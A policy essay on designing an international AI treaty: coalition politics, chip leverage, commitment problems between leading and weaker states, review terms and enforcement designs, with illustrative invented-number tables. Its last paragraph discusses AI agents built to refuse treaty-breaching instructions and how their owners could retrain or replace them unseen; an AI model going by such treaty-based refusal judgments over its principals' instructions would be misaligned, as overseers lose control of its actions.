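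The United States may try to keep other groupings from forming. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc 2026) describes a draft American letter warning 35 countries that they could not also join China's rival AI organisation, which launched in July with 29 founding members. The draft did not name China but ruled out any "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Brookings points out that this could cover a group of middle powers unconnected to Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

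Governments that want to cooperate are already being careful about their relations with the United States. When Britain announced in April 2026 that it would work with other middle powers on AI security, its technology minister, Liz Kendall, said the plan should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. In a March report on the deadlock in AI governance, Chatham House (2026) considers coordination close to impossible under present conditions and advises governments to prepare proposals for the aftermath of an AI crisis. That may be realistic, but a group that waited for a crisis would have to negotiate very quickly, perhaps with less to offer than it has now.

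### Is there anything like plutonium?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that a nuclear-style bargain can work for AI. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. For nuclear weapons, that is plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

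The suppliers' leverage may not last. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that an export restriction hurts at once because buyers cannot quickly approve other suppliers, but over time it encourages them to stockpile, find substitutes and build their own industries. Dutch and European officials make the same argument against the MATCH Act, which they expect to speed up China's work on rival technology. A supplier that threatened a leading AI state would give that state the same incentive.

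Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises continuously with its performance. This would make an AI treaty harder to review, because a leading state could present each improvement in its models as too small to matter, whereas a nuclear test is fairly easy to recognise as a breach. But if freely available models were nearly as good as the best ones, weaker states might manage reasonably well outside the treaty. That would improve their position after a lapse (L in the earlier test) and make their threat to let the treaty lapse more credible.

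The evidence since they wrote is mixed. The apparent smuggling through Malaysia supports them, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites earlier research that found computing power unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny access to it. Control of chips therefore looks like a source of leverage for the next few years, though mostly for the United States and its allies over China. Relying on it for decades in an AI treaty would be very risky.

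Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, which is that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. Whether a state had it would then matter as much as whether a state has nuclear weapons. They call this idea ambiguous and unproven, but MIRI's treaty is meant to address that scenario.

### When the leaders pull away

A bargain is hard to keep if one side expects to become much stronger. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) counts this among the reasons why states fight even though both would do better to settle. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out the steps:

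1. One side is strong now but expects to become weak. It could use its present strength to secure a certain share of whatever the two are disputing.
2. To stop it from doing so, the rising side has to promise it at least that share in future.
3. Once the rising side is stronger, it can get better terms by breaking the promise. If the shift is large and fast enough, it is certain to want to.
4. The declining side foresees this and acts while it still can.

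When they signed, members of an AI treaty would face a choice similar to the one in Powell's explanation of war, although most of them could not fight a leading state. Before a treaty exists, the leading states want the other states' signatures and cooperation. Ten years later, the leading states may have systems that make both unnecessary, and any promise to share the benefits of AI would then depend on their goodwill. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that leading states could easily go back on such promises as the gap in capability grew.

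The earlier test can be extended to two renewals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty has five-year terms and a leading state loses 5 in each term by keeping its promises. The state believes that if it breaks them, there is a 50% chance that the other members will let the treaty lapse at the next vote. It keeps its promises if half of what it would lose from a lapse is more than 5.

| | Leader's loss from a lapse | Half of that loss | Does it keep its promises in the term before the vote? |
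| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Leaders pull ahead:** first vote | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| **Leaders pull ahead:** second vote | 6 | 3 | No |
| **Followers catch up:** first vote | 8 | 4 | No |
| **Followers catch up:** second vote | 16 | 8 | Yes |

If the leaders pull ahead, the first vote protects the weaker parties but the second does not, even though the voting rules are the same. The decline may be steeper than the table suggests, because members that have gone ten years without an AI industry are less able to manage without the treaty. The leader will therefore probably put the chance of a lapse below one in two. A leader that secretly breaks its promises during the first term also benefits from both the AI it develops and the weaker vote it faces next.

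Weaker parties that expect this should seek their benefits early. If the leader values their signatures at 15 for the first term, they could ask for the second term's 5 in advance as well, and the leader would still gain from signing. The advance would have to be something the leader could not easily take back, such as chips installed in the weaker parties' own data centres. The leader would worry that they might take the chips and leave the agreement, so both sides might prefer several deliveries within the first few years.

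If the followers catch up, weaker parties do better by waiting. They should accept modest promises at first and keep their later votes, while the leaders will want a permanent treaty immediately. A group that cannot tell whether the followers will catch up could ask for some concessions early and refuse to give up the second vote.

The two leading states have the same problem with each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance to share power and resources, whoever builds superintelligence first, since each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent to a one in five chance of everything. The paper says such a deal is possible "in principle", but Fearon's difficulty remains, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this race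 and argues that there is a significant risk that the side falling behind would attack first.

### Five years is a long time in AI

World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, it doubles about every seven months and would grow roughly 390-fold between review conferences held every five years. Growth may well slow as companies run short of electricity or money, but even if capacity only doubled each year, it would grow 32-fold between conferences. By comparison, the world's nuclear arsenals took about fifteen years to nearly double, and the NPT's five-yearly reviews still did not restrain them.

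Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. A five-year term is more than eight times as long, so unless the treaty's limits held, the countries signing it could not know which of the two would be ahead at the first vote.

Most countries are falling behind in money and hardware, but it is uncertain whether they are falling behind overall. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, while the EU's main programme for large AI computing centres aims for about €30 billion in total. But weaker countries can use Chinese models that are close to the best and cost very little, and small models are improving. Stanford HAI reports that one open model matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Countries that only use AI may therefore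 keep up fairly well while their ability to build the most advanced systems declines. Their abstention would get its value from that ability, so they should probably plan for their votes to carry less weight later.

Voting more often on the whole treaty may not help, because it could also give the leading states more chances to demand concessions. The USMCA's yearly reviews gave the United States a regular occasion to ask Mexico for more. It would be safer to review the technical limits at least once a year, keep them in force if members disagree, and vote less often on the leading states' benefits.

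### The case against an end date

Finke objects that companies would spend the last years of a treaty preparing to expand. The strength of this objection depends on how likely companies think a lapse is. Suppose a data centre costs 10 and will be worth 15 if the limits end, but nothing if the members renew them. A company should build it only if it thinks the chance of a lapse is above two thirds. But the company could also use the data centre to run existing models. If that made it worth 8 even when the limits were renewed, building would pay at any chance above two sevenths. The objection is therefore strong for any treaty that limits training but lets companies keep buying chips. Drafters could answer it by limiting chips as well, or by keeping the limits in force while something else expires.

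A permanent treaty only partly avoids the problem, because companies can also prepare during a withdrawal notice period or before an amendment that raises the limits. They can lobby at any time, although a fixed date helps them concentrate their effort. Weaker governments and campaigners can use the same date, but they have far less money. In 1995 the side with more diplomats and more to offer made better use of the deadline.

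One state's departure could also end the treaty for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty provided for this explicitly, and MIRI describes how it could happen without such a clause. If one state rushed to build superintelligence and the others doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the limits and join the race. Weaker parties would then lose the treaty because of a dispute between two leading states.

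This danger also gives each leading state a reason to stay. But it does so whether or not the weaker parties have a vote, and it protects only the promises the two leaders made to each other. Neither would leave the treaty because the other had failed to share AI's benefits with Kenya or Brazil.

### Which designs would help?

A treaty could require a separate majority of the non-leading members for each renewal, like the ozone treaty's double majority. This would stop the leaders from renewing a treaty that suited only them, but they could still win over the other members one at a time. If the treaty had 100 non-leading members, including all 35 countries addressed in the American letter, and those 35 followed Washington, the United States would need only 16 more votes for a majority. A two-thirds rule would let 34 states block renewal, and a secret ballot would make it harder to punish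 them. The bigger weakness is that blocking renewal would end the whole treaty, which most of the 34 would fear more than the leaders would. The vote would also give them no leverage over a leader that wanted the treaty to end.

A short first term, perhaps two years, would bring the first vote forward to when the leading states still had reason to care about it. It would also suit governments that are unsure what they are agreeing to, which is consistent with Koremenos's work on fixed terms. It would work best if the leading states had to deliver something measurable before the vote, such as a first shipment of chips or full access for inspectors. But companies would hardly need to change their plans for a limit that might last only two years.

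It looks better to let only the leaders' benefits expire. The safety limits and the ban on new developers would continue, while the members voted periodically on whether to renew something the leaders valued, such as easier access to the members' markets. In the earlier illustration, refusing to renew the whole treaty made sense for a weaker party only if it had a better than even chance of making the leaders perform. Suppose that withdrawing a benefit takes the party from 6 to 5 if the leaders don't respond, and still takes it to 10 if they do. Withdrawing the benefit then makes sense if the chance of success is above one in five. The weaker parties must control the benefit, though. Permission for a training run would give them little leverage if the leader could go ahead without it.

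Conditional obligations would suit countries whose duties require money or effort. A country that policed chip shipments or paid for inspections could suspend part of that work if the promised money did not arrive, as Article 5 of the ozone treaty allows after notice. But chips that slipped through could reach a reckless developer and endanger the country that had let them pass. It would be wiser to attach conditions to duties that are less dangerous to suspend, such as sharing costs or lending staff. Under MIRI's draft, a country that suspended more than that might also face sanctions or sabotage.

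Snapback could work against the leading states. A complaint would suspend their benefits unless a majority voted to continue them. Complainants would need information, so the treaty would have to require that inspectors' findings go to all members, not only the United States and China. They would also need to be able to use the clause more than once. Britain, France and Germany used up most of their leverage over Iran in a single step, whereas a rule that suspended one benefit for six months at a time would leave some leverage for the next dispute. Even so, European or Asian governments would have to enforce the suspension against American or Chinese companies, and their record in 2026 gives little reason to expect that they would.

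A penalty for leaving the treaty would protect weaker parties if it hurt the leaders as much as everyone else. MIRI's draft would require the United States to give up its chips, but nobody could make it do so, and a deposit would be more believable. Each leader could pay money into an account held by several other governments and lose it on leaving. The deposit would have to grow with the leader's industry, since a sum that seemed large at signing might be trivial five years later. No leading state has offered such a deposit, and other states would have to ask for it before signing, while the leaders still wanted their signatures.

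*Treaty-Following AI* proposes, more speculatively, that states deploy AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. If such agents administered a leading state's payments or its sharing of computing power, a later government would find it harder to stop either one quietly, and the paper suggests that promises to share future benefits could become nearly irrevocable. But the leading state would still own the agents and could retrain or replace them. The other members would need continuing access to its data centres to know whether it had done so.
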